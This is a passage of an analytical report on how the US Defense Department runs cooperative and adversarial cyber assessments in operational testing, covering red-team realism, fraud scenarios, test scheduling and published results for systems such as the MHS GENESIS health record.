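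The third substitute is expert judgement. Where safety or operational concerns ruled out measuring a mission effect in either the real setting or a simulation, DOT&E allowed independent experts to rate it as minor, major or severe. These ratings are cheap and safe, and experienced sailors may well know what losing the steering would mean. But the experts are predicting an event they haven't observed. They may overlook knock-on failures or improvised solutions, and two panels could call different losses "major". The ratings also can't be used in the timing comparison, which requires durations in minutes.

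Testers can combine these substitutes. They might attack a copy of the controller on a range to establish that it fails, then use a white card at sea to see how the crew copes. The two tests together are stronger than either alone, but they don't show how the crew would behave in the confusing minutes before anyone understood the fault.

Even without substitutes, the observed harm may understate what an enemy could do. OPTEVFOR's red team doesn't carry out destructive attacks, and it may try only some of the possible routes to a target. The mission effects seen during the test are therefore often milder than those described in the written deficiencies. The 2024 manual could narrow this gap because it requires program managers to provide disposable test articles when destructive testing of critical assets requires them. For now, it helps to check whether observers saw a reported effect or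 analysts inferred it.

### The chance of harm once an attacker has access

Testers often give the red team access at the start, for instance by handing over an ordinary user's login. DOT&E encouraged this in 2016 because years of testing had shown that a dedicated adversary, given enough time, could use compromised credentials to get into networks. A red team that spent most of its visit looking for a password also had little time left to test anything else. Test agencies were to obtain suitable credentials for the team or extend the schedule so that it could find its own.

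This is a reasonable way to spend a short test, but it changes what the result means. If an attacker needs a given kind of access to do harm, then

chance of harm = chance of gaining access × chance of harm once the attacker has access.

A test that starts from granted access provides evidence only about how likely an attacker who already has access is to disrupt the mission. Suppose a red team with a user's login disrupts the mission in eight of ten attempts, or 80 percent. The overall chance of disruption is 4 percent if a real attacker has a 5 percent chance of obtaining such a login during a deployment, and 40 percent if that chance is 50 percent. The test results would be the same in both cases. Most real tests probably have too few comparable attempts to support even the 80 percent figure, so testers should be cautious about expressing either probability as a number.

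Giving the red team access can also distort the last term. A real intruder has to break in first and may set off an alarm, which would put the defenders on alert before the attack on the mission began. The red team skips that stage, so the test may make the defenders look worse than they are. But a real intruder who spent months getting in would have learned a great deal about the network, and might do more damage than a team that was given a login.

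Giving the testers a login is realistic when they simulate an insider, because an employee already has one. But a technical test can't measure the chance that someone the organisation trusts will turn against it.

DOT&E's 2016 argument that determined attackers usually get in is a good reason to plan for an intrusion, but a program manager can't use it to judge whether a particular system's outer defences are better or worse than average. Testers can preserve some evidence on that question by having the red team try to break in first and granting it access only if it fails. The failed attempts stay in the record, although a red team's failure over a week is only weak evidence that an attacker with a year would fail.

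### Mission effects measured in money

An attacker who succeeds against a financial system may steal money, which is an unusually concrete mission effect. Testers examine this risk in a cyber economic vulnerability assessment, which DOT&E's *Cyber Economic Vulnerability Assessments (CEVA)* (2015) introduced for systems that handle payments, budgets or other business functions. The office's 2014 procedures had already required testers to evaluate fraud alongside other mission effects. The Pentagon cancelled the 2015 memorandum in December 2024 but incorporated the subject into the 2024 manual, which directs testers to document fraud, embezzlement and significant economic losses. According to OPTEVFOR, the February 2025 guidebook also has an appendix of requirements for these assessments.

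The 2015 procedure begins with scenarios, which range from small frauds to attacks that could damage the finances of the department or the government. Testers base them on intelligence about real intrusions, including those security companies have reported in commercial industries. A scenario can have several parts, so while the main attack diverts money, a second might shift the blame to someone else and a third might put pressure on the employees who run the process.

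Technical skill isn't enough to carry out such a scenario. In a hypothetical case, the red team takes over a clerk's account and creates a false supplier. The system might not let the same person create a supplier and approve its invoices, so the team also needs an approver's account or a way around the rule. DOT&E therefore wanted the red team to include someone who knew the system's business processes and someone who knew how to turn access into an economic effect.

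The example schedule includes a tabletop exercise about 90 days before the attack. In it, participants talk through the attackers' moves and the defenders' replies. The red team begins actively scanning for a route to the system 30 days before the attack and starts to take up positions on the network two weeks before. It then tries to gain unauthorized access to the live system. If it can't, it continues as an insider. It starts to carry out the scenarios about a week after it first tries to break in.

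The defenders take part in the tabletop exercise and sign the ground rules a month before the attack. DOT&E expected them to do their normal daily work during it, but they have already rehearsed the scenarios. If they still miss the attack, that is strong evidence of a problem. Because they may have been looking for a rehearsed ploy, such as a false supplier, a successful detection is weaker evidence of how they would perform on a normal day.

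Testers can't steal public money to test a payment system's defenses, so the ground rules may stop the red team just before it causes an effect. The team then demonstrates the rest of the attack on a separate copy of the system. This can show that the software would accept the fraudulent payment, but not whether an accountant in the real office would have questioned it.

The size of the payment isn't a good measure of the loss either, since the testers chose it. A better estimate would combine the largest payment that escapes review with the time before someone discovers the fraud. In a hypothetical case where an attacker could send $10,000 a day to the false supplier and the office compares its records with the bank's every 30 days, the loss could reach $300,000 before the first check. This is the financial version of the timing comparison, and it also relies on an estimate, because a two-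 or three-week test would end before the monthly check.

Alongside the attack, analysts search the system's real transactions for signs of existing fraud. DOT&E suggested starting with two years of data. Software flags oddities such as duplicate invoices, payments far above a supplier's average, invoices dated before their orders, and purchases split into smaller orders to stay below an approval limit. Fraud experts or people who know the data then review the flagged entries, many of which may be clerical errors. The search could uncover past theft, which the red team's attack can't do, but it would miss fraud that resembles normal business.

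## How closely the test attackers resemble real ones

A commander can use an adversarial assessment to predict how a unit would fare against a real enemy only if the red team attacks roughly as that enemy would. The Pentagon calls such an attack threat-representative, meaning its methods, skill and aims match those intelligence agencies attribute to a likely attacker. The test office has reported for years that most test attackers are too weak, though at least one senior program official has complained that they are unreasonably strong.

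### What makes an attack threat-representative

Testers base their imitation of real attackers on intelligence. DOT&E (2014) called for "validated and representative" threat activity, and DOT&E (2018) asked planners to cite the latest assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and any threat documents that a service had validated for the system. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the instruction that governs these teams, the DIA studies how adversaries operate and writes profiles of them. If a profile shows that a group steals administrators' passwords and then waits for weeks before acting, a red team playing that group should do the same.

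Test teams don't receive some of the intelligence they need to imitate real attackers. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a chapter of its report for fiscal year 2022, noted that high classification levels kept assessment teams from fully imitating advanced adversaries. The tests therefore probably omit some of the most dangerous methods.

The 2018 guide also specified how strong an attacker planners should assume: "An advanced cyber threat is appropriate for all systems." DOT&E's annual reports classify attackers as nascent, limited, moderate or advanced, where advanced means as skilled as a capable nation state. So even the planners of a payroll system can't assume that only amateurs will attack it. But the test may fall short of the plan if no available team is skilled enough to imitate an advanced attacker.

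Red teams need certification from the NSA, which evaluates how well they can imitate adversaries and whether they can work on military networks with minimal risk. US Cyber Command then accredits them and issues standing ground rules. The 2024 instruction was partly a response to an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024), the inspector general found that each part of the department had its own way of staffing and training its teams, developing their tools and choosing their missions. Two certified teams could therefore differ a good deal in strength.

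The instruction assigns these teams to attack systems the department is buying, assess networks in daily use and play the enemy in exercises. A program that needs an adversarial assessment has to compete with network assessments and exercises for a team.

Realism also depends on whether the attackers start as outsiders, nearsiders or insiders. At an air base, for example, the outsider might start on the public internet, the nearsider on the base's own network and the insider at a planning clerk's desk. A moderately skilled insider may do more damage than a brilliant outsider. Real attackers can also change position. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* reported that red teams had again broken into buildings and gained access that remote attackers could then exploit.

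Rules of engagement set out what the red team may do and who must be told. The 2024 instruction provides for trusted agents, people at each affected site who are told of the operation in advance and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Without these agents, defenders might mistake the test for a real intrusion or, worse, dismiss a real intrusion as part of the test. The rules are necessary, but a foreign intelligence service doesn't operate under similar ones.

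### Why the quiet attacks come first

DOT&E's 2016 instruction to move from quiet to obvious activity gives testers a scale for measuring how well defenders detect attacks. Suppose a red team prepares five levels of activity and moves up one level each day. At level 1, the team logs in with a clerk's stolen password during the clerk's normal hours and uses only software already on the machine. At level 5, it scans every computer on the base within ten minutes.

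If the defenders first notice something at level 3, they would probably miss an intruder who was as careful as the red team was at levels 1 and 2. Testing only at level 5 would have recorded a detection and testing only at level 1 a miss, but neither would have shown how careful an intruder has to be to go unnoticed.

The order of attacks matters because a loud one changes the defenders' behaviour. After a scan of the whole base, they would probably search the logs more closely and might find a stolen login they would ordinarily have overlooked. They might also remove the red team before it could try anything quieter. Starting quietly avoids both problems, though traces can still build up. An alert on the third day may be partly due to odd logins on the first two, so analysts need to check which event triggered it.

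Even attackers at the bottom of the scale can be hard to detect. *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2016, described red teams that, once inside, relied on stolen credentials and the network's own tools. Defenders had no sensors that could tell this from legitimate use, so they had to spot unusual behaviour, and few had the tools to do that.

The method can't test defenders against attackers who are quieter than the red team. Defenders who catch level 1 can detect this team's quietest work, but a state attacker may be much quieter. A miss at level 5 is easier to interpret, because defenders who overlook a scan of the whole base would be unlikely to notice anything subtler.

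### The case that the attacks are too weak

DOT&E has repeatedly made this criticism of its own tests. In its 2016 chapter, it reported that many of the Pentagon's best operators had left for private companies over the previous seven years, while demand for red teams had more than doubled. The shortage had delayed operational tests and left the remaining operators too busy to train enough, so they were falling behind advanced attackers.

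According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, DOT&E wrote in a later report, probably the one for fiscal year 2018, that there "remains a gap" between red teams and the most capable attackers. In the chapter for fiscal year 2019, the office called it "a widening gap". DOT&E monitored more than 60 operational tests across 36 programs that year, and in most of the tests the attack was significantly more limited than an advanced adversary's would be. Several red teams imitated enemy malware and tactics well, but most worked at the moderate level or below, and none could routinely match an advanced nation state. Several certified teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively, and they risked losing their certification.

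By fiscal year 2022, DOT&E was describing "a large gap" that affected both exercises and operational tests. Its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal year 2023 called the teams "under-staffed and under-resourced" and said that replacing the experienced operators they had lost would take many years. That chapter is mainly about exercises, but DOT&E warned that the shortage would also harm the testing of new systems.

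These statements need some caution because DOT&E was asking for more red-team resources in the same chapters. It also published no measurements of the gap, so outsiders can't tell how much it grew between 2018 and 2022. But DOT&E had little reason to invent a weakness in tests it had approved itself.

The best public evidence on why test attackers differ from real ones concerns time. A test or exercise typically gives the red team one or two weeks. DOT&E therefore arranged for some certified teams to stay on military commands' networks for much longer, in what it calls persistent cyber operations. By 2016, these teams had found serious weaknesses that more than a decade of short exercises had missed. The long operations drew on existing red teams, so the extra time probably explains much of the difference. By 2023, the long-term teams were handing their access to the teams that attacked during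 exercises, which could then start from footholds that had taken far longer than an exercise to establish. Tests of a new system that has not yet joined a working network can't benefit this way.

People and tools are scarce too. DOT&E listed eight certified red teams in fiscal year 2019, when there were more than 60 operational tests and 38 other assessment events, although not every event needed a red team. For 2022, it also cited the problems of limited tools, weak tactics and a failure to plan attacks as complete campaigns. To compensate, DOT&E can add specialists from national laboratories, universities and industry. In 2022, these specialists supported tests of the F-35 and F-22 fighters and a new nuclear missile, so a few prominent programs may face much better attackers than ordinary programs do.

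The rules of the tests also make the attackers less realistic. In 2019, DOT&E reported that most exercises and tests did not let red teams cause major effects, a lack of realism it said it had been reporting for more than a decade. The limits made the attacks milder and left the people under attack with no serious failure to recover from. In 2022, DOT&E added that commands usually gave their training objectives priority over a realistic cyber threat. A commander who has brought thousands of people together to rehearse a campaign understandably doesn't want to lose the network early in the exercise. But this leaves DOT&E with little evidence about how those people would cope if they did lose it.

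In its fiscal year 2025 report, published in March 2026, DOT&E asked for "significant and sustained investments" in test infrastructure, partly so that testers could imitate threats enabled by software and AI. The request covers much more than red teams, including hypersonic weapons and lasers. It suggests that the Pentagon still can't reproduce some of the attacks it expects, but it doesn't show that red teams have acquired AI tools to close that gap.

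According to earlier reports, DOT&E had begun by 2019 to develop semi-automated tools that combined human attackers with AI, to help meet the demand for assessments. In a separate effort, it was working in 2023 on methods of attacking AI systems and planned to train red teams in those methods. Only the semi-automated tools would let a small team do the work of a larger one. Enemies can also use AI to attack, so the gap between red teams and real attackers will shrink only if red teams gain more from such tools than real attackers do.

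### The case that the attacks are too strong

One unnamed program executive officer, who oversaw a group of Pentagon programs, made the opposite complaint, writing that it was "nearly impossible" for a program to earn a rating of "survivable" in an operational test. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, had asked his program executive officers for candid assessments, and he printed a selection without comment in *Improving Acquisition From Within* (Kendall, 2016). A NATO paper attributes the complaint to Kendall rather than to the officer.

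The officer objected that the criteria were poorly defined, and that a program that met its requirements could still fail by standards the testers had set independently. The officer also said the attackers were often too strong for the defenders, with a nation-state threat set against a brigade of a few thousand soldiers. In the officer's view, tests relied too heavily on insiders and gave too little weight to "defense in depth", the layers of protection around a system. The officer wanted standard rules of engagement, permission to bring in outside cyber protection teams, and reports that judged the program rather than the whole network.

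DOT&E's own findings support part of this. The office has written that cyber threats and vulnerabilities were repeatedly "a major reason" for judging a system not survivable. But we would expect a high failure rate whether the tests were unfair or the systems were weak.

The strength of the attackers helps distinguish between these explanations. According to DOT&E's 2016 chapter, published within months of the complaint, red teams at the moderate level or below routinely got into military networks and stayed there unnoticed for long periods. Three years later, no team could routinely reach the nation-state level. Some brigades may have faced an exceptionally strong team, but most failures in this period probably didn't require one.

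The main reply to the brigade objection is that a unit doesn't choose its attacker. A state at war with the United States would have every reason to use its cyber forces against a brigade it was fighting, even if the brigade had only a few administrators. DOT&E made a similar point in 2016 when it argued that training in a benign environment was unacceptable in every other kind of warfare.

DOT&E applied the same reasoning to physical weapons in tests of armoured vehicles. According to the *Introduction* to its 2016 report, the program office for a family of mine-resistant vehicles planned to test them only against explosives of the size named in their requirements. Enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan were already using larger bombs, so a vehicle could have met its requirement and still failed to protect its crew. DOT&E insisted on testing against the larger bombs. The tests exposed serious weaknesses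 and large differences between the models, and the program office changed the designs.

The comparison is imperfect because the larger bombs were documented in combat, whereas planners have to estimate which cyber weapons a state would use against a brigade. A state might also save its best attacks for more valuable targets, since an attack that depends on a secret software flaw may stop working once the victim discovers it. Both points are reasons to test against a range of attackers, including moderate ones, but they don't justify leaving out the advanced attacker.

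The complaint about insiders arises partly because red teams are given a login to save time. A program manager sees this as simulating an improbable traitor, while the testers may intend it to represent a foreign hacker with a stolen password. Testers could avoid much of this dispute by stating in their reports which one they mean.

The officer has a stronger argument about the surrounding defences. Outside defenders were already supposed to take part in tests, but they may not help much even when they do. In 2016, the office found that many of the cyber protection teams lacked adequate training or equipment and were often slow to deploy. In 2022, it reported that defences at higher levels had failed without the organisations that depended on them knowing. A brigade could fail its mission this way even if the new system worked as designed. The commander still needs to know that the mission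 failed, but it would be wrong to blame the program for a fault in someone else's firewall, so the fairest report would give both findings separately.

### What a successful or failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that the system, as configured and defended that day, can be beaten by an attacker with the red team's skill, time and starting access. A more capable attacker with the same access could presumably do it too, so if a moderately capable team stops a brigade's mission, a program manager can't dismiss the finding by saying that nation states are unfair opponents. But an amateur might never manage an attack that an elite team carried out using a login and network diagrams supplied by the program.

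A failed attack supports conclusions about attackers who are no stronger than the red team. How much it should reassure anyone about stronger ones depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness that a state could exploit. Suppose that before a test, analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that a state could defeat the system. If it could, a limited red team would have a 30 percent chance of succeeding in the test. If it couldn't, the red team would always fail. After a failed attack, the chance that a state could defeat the system is

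(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41.

The test has reduced the analysts' estimate only from 50 to 41 percent. If the red team would succeed 90 percent of the time against a system that a state could defeat, the estimate would fall to about 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the quality of the red team matters most when it fails. Repeating the test with the same limited team would help less than the formula suggests, because the team would probably use the same tools and overlook the same things.

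Analysts also need to know why an attack failed. If the defenders blocked it, that is evidence about the defence. If the red team ran out of time, the evidence is weaker. If the rules required the team to stop, the remaining steps were untested and shouldn't be reported as failures.

The attackers' starting position also matters. In 2023, DOT&E found that most of the commands it assessed had effective outer defences, but that red teams generally succeeded once they were inside. An outsider's failure at one of those commands would have revealed little about what an insider could do. The year before, red teams at two or more commands had failed to break in or move around even after being given access to the network. That is much better evidence of a strong defence, because the defenders couldn't rely on their outer defences. It still doesn't show that they would stop an advanced state, since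 DOT&E reported in the same chapter that the attacks in most exercises were well below that level.

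## What passes from the first phase to the second

A red team's chances depend on its skill and on its knowledge of the system, much of which comes from the cooperative assessment. The program office can use the same findings to repair weaknesses before the attack. In 2014, DOT&E called for test agencies to share their results so that programs could correct deficiencies, and it allowed red teams to use the data in place of reconnaissance, the study of a target that precedes an attack. The officials who approve systems for use were also to see the results if a serious finding might require changes or a retest.

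The two uses partly conflict. At the air base in the earlier examples, testers might find that a maintenance account on the planning server still has its factory password. The program can change the password in an afternoon, and the red team then loses its easiest way in. But most of what the team learned about the system stays accurate after such repairs, including that this server holds the loading plans and which machines can reach it.

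### Time for repairs and the age of the findings

In its 2018 guide, DOT&E wanted agencies to finish the cooperative assessment, "if possible", early enough for programs to fix weaknesses before the adversarial assessment, but late enough for the findings to help in planning it. DOT&E did not specify a number of days between the two.

Sometimes there is no date when the repairs are finished and the first phase's findings still describe the software in use. Suppose the base's planning software gets a new release every eight weeks and a serious repair takes twelve. If the red team attacks in week 6, the findings are still current but the repair is unfinished. By week 13 the repair is in place, but the base is running a new release that nobody has examined.

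OPTEVFOR asks three questions to decide whether a system that has already been through an operational cyber test needs another: has the program office changed the system to correct deficiencies, have any changes opened new routes of attack, and have new threats appeared? The same questions apply to the interval between the two assessments, since a "yes" to any of them means that some of the first assessment's findings may be out of date. A program office that uses the interval well will have corrected deficiencies, so its answer to the first question will always be "yes".

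A repair can also create a weakness. If the program closes a shared folder that testers exploited, the planning staff might start carrying files between machines on USB sticks, a route nobody has tested. The Department of War requires developmental testers to verify that fixes work and don't introduce exploitable weaknesses. A similar check shortly before the adversarial assessment would be sensible, though it would take up some of the time between the two phases.

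Some weaknesses can't be repaired in time, or at all. Under the same manual, testers identify the traces that an attempt to exploit these weaknesses would leave, so that operators and defenders can watch for them. If the defenders later catch the red team this way, that is evidence of how they will perform in service only if they keep watching for those traces after the test.

The availability of ships and aircraft also limits the interval between the two assessments. OPTEVFOR prefers to run both on the same ship or aircraft, which may not stay available while a contractor rewrites software. It can instead run the cooperative assessment in a laboratory, but in the Navy's experience this has lengthened the adversarial assessment, because the team first has to check which laboratory findings hold on the real system.

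Programs can still make repairs after the attack, and OPTEVFOR can verify them by reviewing them or testing the system again. But verification doesn't change a rating of "not cyber survivable", so programs have a strong reason to fix the weaknesses they can in the interval before the attack.

### The official schedule

Planning for the assessments begins about a year ahead:

| When | What the test agency does |
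|---|---|
| 360 days before the test | Gives the test office a first briefing on the test concept |
| 180 days before | Gives a second concept briefing |
| 60 days before | Delivers the final test plan |
| Within 30 days after each phase | Delivers that phase's data |

The concept briefings let the test office object to the scope of a test before the agency has booked a red team or a ship. In the Navy, the program office must get the money to OPTEVFOR at least 45 days before the test, because most of OPTEVFOR's red team are contractors. OPTEVFOR may cancel the test if the money is late.

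The last two deadlines affect how long the interval should be. If an agency writes a separate plan for the adversarial assessment and wants to base it on the delivered data, the cooperative assessment has to end at least 90 days before the attack, to allow 30 days for the data and 60 for the plan. This leaves no time to analyse the findings. Agencies can avoid the problem by covering both assessments in one plan, but then they have to finish it before anyone has found a weakness. They can describe the attackers' starting positions and general aims in advance and add the details once the findings arrive.

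In its 2014 checklist for master plans, DOT&E asked whether the cyber team would issue a separate report and provide its data before the adversarial assessment. If the answer is no, the program may have no written record of the problems it needs to fix.

The interim guidebook of February 2025 advises against running the two assessments back to back. One good reason to separate them is that a two-week attack starting the next day could end before the data from the cooperative assessment were due. The program could change a few passwords in that time but couldn't redesign a login system. The defenders would remember the previous week's alarms and might still be sorting them from new ones. Testers might also have left accounts or tools on the network, which could give the red team a foothold that no real attacker would have.

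Agencies may be tempted to run the two phases together because this requires only one trip and one period of ship time, and the red team may be booked for months afterwards. When an agency has no choice, its report should state that the program had no real chance to make repairs. A successful attack through a weakness found the week before shows that the weakness matters to the mission, but not that the program would have left it unfixed.

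### Whether the red team learns too much

Program managers might object that a red team given the cooperative testers' findings, which were made with the program's help, knows more than any real attacker would. If the findings include a tested route to the planning server, the red team may need only an hour to follow a route that the cooperative testers took a week to find.

The usual defense of giving the red team the cooperative assessment's findings is that they make up for its lack of time. The red team has a week or two on site, whereas a foreign intelligence service could spend months on the same target. It could buy the same commercial equipment and study it at home, steal documents from a contractor, or quietly watch the network from a compromised account. The results of DOT&E's long-running red-team operations support this argument.

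DOT&E accepted this reasoning in 2014, but it also let the red team use the data to make sure that the test covered every critical vulnerability. This second use is unrelated to realism, and a team that uses the data this way may well know more than the enemy would.

The 2014 memorandum allowed the substitution for reconnaissance "when necessary". The 2018 guide dropped that qualification, and both it and the Navy's 2025 handbook describe reconnaissance as a normal function of the cooperative assessment. If practice followed the wording, the exception has become routine, and the objection deserves more attention than it did in 2014.

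The reply fails when a real attacker couldn't have learned the same things with more time. Some findings, for example, depend on opening a locked cabinet or reading a design document that exists only on an isolated network. The reply also fails when the system changes faster than an outsider can study it, as when administrators rebuild the servers every week with new credentials. It doesn't apply to a test that imitates a moderately capable attacker, who may not have months to spend on one air base.

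Reconnaissance also carries a risk of discovery, which a team that receives the findings avoids. Suppose a real attacker would have to probe the network 20 times to learn what the report contains, and defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each probe. If the chances are independent, the probability that they notice at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The defenders would have had a 64 percent chance of a warning before the attack began. Real probes aren't independent, because defenders who miss one kind of activity will probably miss it again, so the true figure could be much lower. An attacker who learned everything from stolen documents would not risk detection on the network before the attack.

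Testers can limit the problem by having the red team try its own reconnaissance first and by recording each finding it later uses from the first phase. Analysts can then ask how an enemy might have learned the same thing. A route that anyone could work out from a manufacturer's public manual is fair to give the team, but one from an engineer's private remark is much harder to justify as realistic.

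### Reading the two results together

The two assessments can disagree, and their results are often more informative together than alone. In the table, "few" and "many" refer to weaknesses that were still open when the attack began. Defenders succeed if they preserve the mission.

| Weaknesses | Defenders | What it implies | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Successful | The best result, though only as reliable as the two teams | Check how skilled the testers were and how much they tried |
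| Few | Unsuccessful | The search missed something, a change opened a new route, or the attackers used legitimate access | Trace the route and find out why the defence failed |
| Many | Successful | People or backup procedures made up for a weak system, or the attackers missed the worst routes | Repair the system, and check how many routes the attackers tried |
| Many | Unsuccessful | The system is weak and its defence doesn't compensate | Repair first the weaknesses that led to mission effects |

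The number of flaws is only a rough guide, because one flaw that lets any user rewrite the loading plans is worse than thirty that reveal a printer's version number. The words in the first column therefore have to reflect severity as well.

The second row is probably the most useful to a program manager who thinks the cooperative assessment was enough. An attacker who logs in with a clerk's stolen password may not need a software flaw, so having few known technical weaknesses offers little protection against that attack.

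The third row gives managers a reason not to skip the cooperative assessment. Suppose that assessment finds twelve routes to the planning server and the red team has time to try three. If the defenders block all three, the red team's results alone look like a clear success for the defenders. Only the cooperative findings show the other nine routes, any of which might work at night or after the best administrator has moved to another base.

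The Navy sometimes uses a cooperative assessment by itself. When the fleet needs a system urgently, OPTEVFOR suggests one tailored to the request, which reports on weaknesses in the system's ability to prevent an attack. This is a reasonable use of a few days, provided commanders understand that they have learned very little about the system's ability to detect an attack or recover from one.

### The matching pair in development

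Programs can find many of these weaknesses earlier. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) divided all cyber testing into six phases, of which the cooperative and adversarial assessments were the last two. Before them came two developmental tests with a similar relationship:

- **Cooperative vulnerability identification:** contractors and government testers looked for weaknesses while the system was still being built, then repeated tests to confirm that the repairs worked.
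- **Adversarial cybersecurity developmental testing:** a combined contractor and government team attacked critical functions in a mission context.

The first two phases were planning work, covering the system's requirements and the routes an attacker might take. Teams were to repeat both phases before the cooperative assessment because the system had probably changed since the developmental tests.

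The two developmental assessments didn't always work as intended. According to the 2021 slides from NDIA, contracts for developmental testing focused on obtaining an authorization to operate, mainly through scans and standard settings. Red teams in operational tests then showed that authorized systems were vulnerable, typically to low-level tactics. The slides don't give the number of systems, but weaknesses exposed by such tactics should have been found before operational testing.

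The Pentagon has since dropped the names. DAU described a new policy that would replace the six phases and both developmental terms with a repeating cycle of planning, preparation, testing, evaluation and reporting. Testers at OPTEVFOR still referred to "phase 3 and 4 events" in October 2025.

Under the Department of War's February 2026 manual, developmental testers follow a "test-fix-test" cycle in which they find a weakness, the developer repairs it and they test again. They must finish verifying the repairs before the final review that clears a system for operational testing. If programs meet that deadline, testers in the later cooperative assessment should find fewer old faults and can concentrate on faults that appear only with real users on a real network.

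### Combined testing

Using cooperative and adversarial methods in the same developmental event is often called purple teaming. The manual allows this but requires testers to keep the two activities from interfering with each other. For example, an open scan could set off hundreds of alarms that hide a quiet intrusion five minutes later, and analysts couldn't then tell whether the defenders would normally have caught the intruder.

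Purple teaming differs from integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers share an event but evaluate the data independently. The manual uses "combined test" to mean one in which some testers simulate an attack while others measure something else, such as reliability. When government organisations share a cyber test, each must have its own approved objectives.

In the introduction to its March 2026 annual report, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, called for measures to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. It wants to collect operationally relevant data as early as possible and find cyber vulnerabilities while they are cheaper to fix.

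Operational testers could save a good deal of time by attending developmental events, because if the conditions are realistic enough, they needn't repeat the same scans six months later. OPTEVFOR already accepts that operationally relevant developmental events may reduce the scope of its own tests. Frequent small tests would also suit software that changes every few weeks, because the findings would have less time to go out of date.

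But data from a developmental attack may not show how a military unit would cope with a capable enemy. Under the Department of War's manual, adversarial tactics are to be "collaborative" so that testers make the best use of short test periods. Real operators and defenders take part where practical, and proxies may stand in for the defenders. Tests on closed ranges don't need a certified red team. These rules are sensible for finding faults during development, but an attack conducted under all of them would be weak evidence for an operational assessment.

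Independent evaluation can't fully solve this problem, because even if separate teams of analysts study the same records, neither can measure a response that the defenders held back. The test conditions therefore have to suit the operational question before testing starts. In 2014, DOT&E allowed agencies to merge the cooperative assessment with developmental testing only if the environment was realistic and the office approved in advance.

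The cooperative assessment is much easier to combine with other testing than the adversarial one. By 2018, DOT&E had accepted that data for the cooperative assessment could come from a series of events, and testers lose little by spreading an open search over several months. An adversarial assessment needs the finished system, its real users and defenders who are free to act, all at the same time. Programs could get most of the time savings by gathering cooperative findings throughout development and keeping one separate attack on the version that units will receive. In its March 2026 introduction, DOT&E didn't specify whether that attack would remain separate.

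## Results from individual programs

DOT&E publishes little about any single test. In its annual report, it devotes a few pages to most systems and perhaps one paragraph to their cyber results, keeping the details for classified reports. Readers can usually learn when each phase took place, who carried it out and whether DOT&E judged the system "survivable", meaning roughly that its users could still do their job under attack. They seldom learn what the attackers did or which part of the mission they disrupted.

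Four systems still have a useful public record of both phases. One holds the military's medical records, another manages the Army's personnel, a third issues digital identities, and the fourth shows commanders where forces are.

| System | Cooperative assessment | Adversarial assessment | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health record, first round | Nov 2017 to June 2018 | Sept 2018 | Not survivable |
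| Health record, second round | July–Aug 2019 and Jan 2020 | Aug–Sept 2020 | Not survivable, but better defended |
| Army personnel system, Release 2 | Aug 2018 | Jan–Feb 2019 | Survivable against a limited outsider |
| Army personnel system, Release 3 | June–Aug 2022 | May 2023 | Findings classified, later repaired |
| Certificates for network devices | Feb 2018 | June 2018 | Classified |
| Command and control system | Dec 2015 to Jan 2016 | Dec 2015 to Jan 2016 | Open to a limited-to-moderate attacker |
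| Its force-planning component | Jan–Feb 2018 | Feb–March 2018 | Test inadequate |

The Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC), which tests systems that several services share, ran all of these assessments except those of the Army's personnel system. The Army Test and Evaluation Command ran those.

### A health record with better defenders but the same verdict

MHS GENESIS keeps a single medical record for each patient, which military hospitals share with the Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff use the system in pharmacies, laboratories and operating rooms, and for billing. In its fiscal year 2018 report, DOT&E described plans to give the system to 205,000 staff who looked after 9.4 million people.

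The first cooperative assessment covered three places where an attacker might get at the record. JITC and a Navy red team examined the commercial data centre in Kansas City, then the medical devices that connect to the record, and finally the computers that staff used at Madigan Army Medical Center in Washington State. In September 2018 the red team attacked as an outsider, a nearsider and an insider. All three attacks succeeded, and DOT&E judged the record not survivable.

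The outsider also succeeded, so the complaint that tests rely too heavily on insiders hardly applies here. But DOT&E put the details in a separate classified report, so the public can't tell whether any of the attackers copied records, altered them or stopped a clinic from working, which would affect patients in very different ways.

The tests also came late. DOT&E had expected the cooperative assessment in February and March 2017 and the attack that July and August. By the time the attack took place, staff at the first four sites had been using the record for 11 to 19 months. The program had also had a warning by then from tests of a related system for exchanging medical data. That system went through both phases at Walter Reed, a large military hospital, in May and late August 2017, and DOT&E judged it not survivable either.

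After the 2018 attack, the program office formed a working group to organise repairs and held a tabletop exercise that identified 12 possible threats to the system. JITC returned to the data centre in July 2019. According to DOT&E, the program had fixed 9 of the 20 known vulnerabilities, but the testers found 7 new ones, which left 18 open. DOT&E blamed the vendor's lack of progress and warned that patient records were at risk. The new vulnerabilities might have come from a software upgrade that April, or the earlier testers might have missed them.

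The second attack, in August 2020, covered the data centre and a hospital at Travis Air Force Base in California. In *DoD Healthcare Management System Modernization (DHMSM®)*, a chapter of its fiscal year 2020 report, DOT&E found that defenders were better than before at detecting and containing the red team. The cooperative assessments could not have shown this, because defenders hold back their response during them.

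The record was still not survivable. Of 39 vulnerabilities from earlier tests, 18 remained open, and testers had found another 15. The later figures covered a hospital as well as the data centre, so the total of 33 doesn't prove that security had got worse since 2019. But these weaknesses help explain how the defenders could improve without changing the verdict, since they would have had to stop every attack that could seriously harm the hospital's work.

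The program office continued deployment anyway, bringing the record to ten more sites 25 days after the attack ended. About 30 percent of the intended users had it by the end of July 2021, when DOT&E again judged it not survivable "despite ongoing cybersecurity improvements". DOT&E recommended testing the vendor's data storage for weaknesses that might expose patients' information.

The Defense Health Agency began persistent cyber operations against the record in August 2020, which DOT&E called one of the best ways to improve the record's defences. By March 2024 every major military medical facility had the record. DOT&E reported in fiscal year 2024 that the program office was still paying for the cyber operations.

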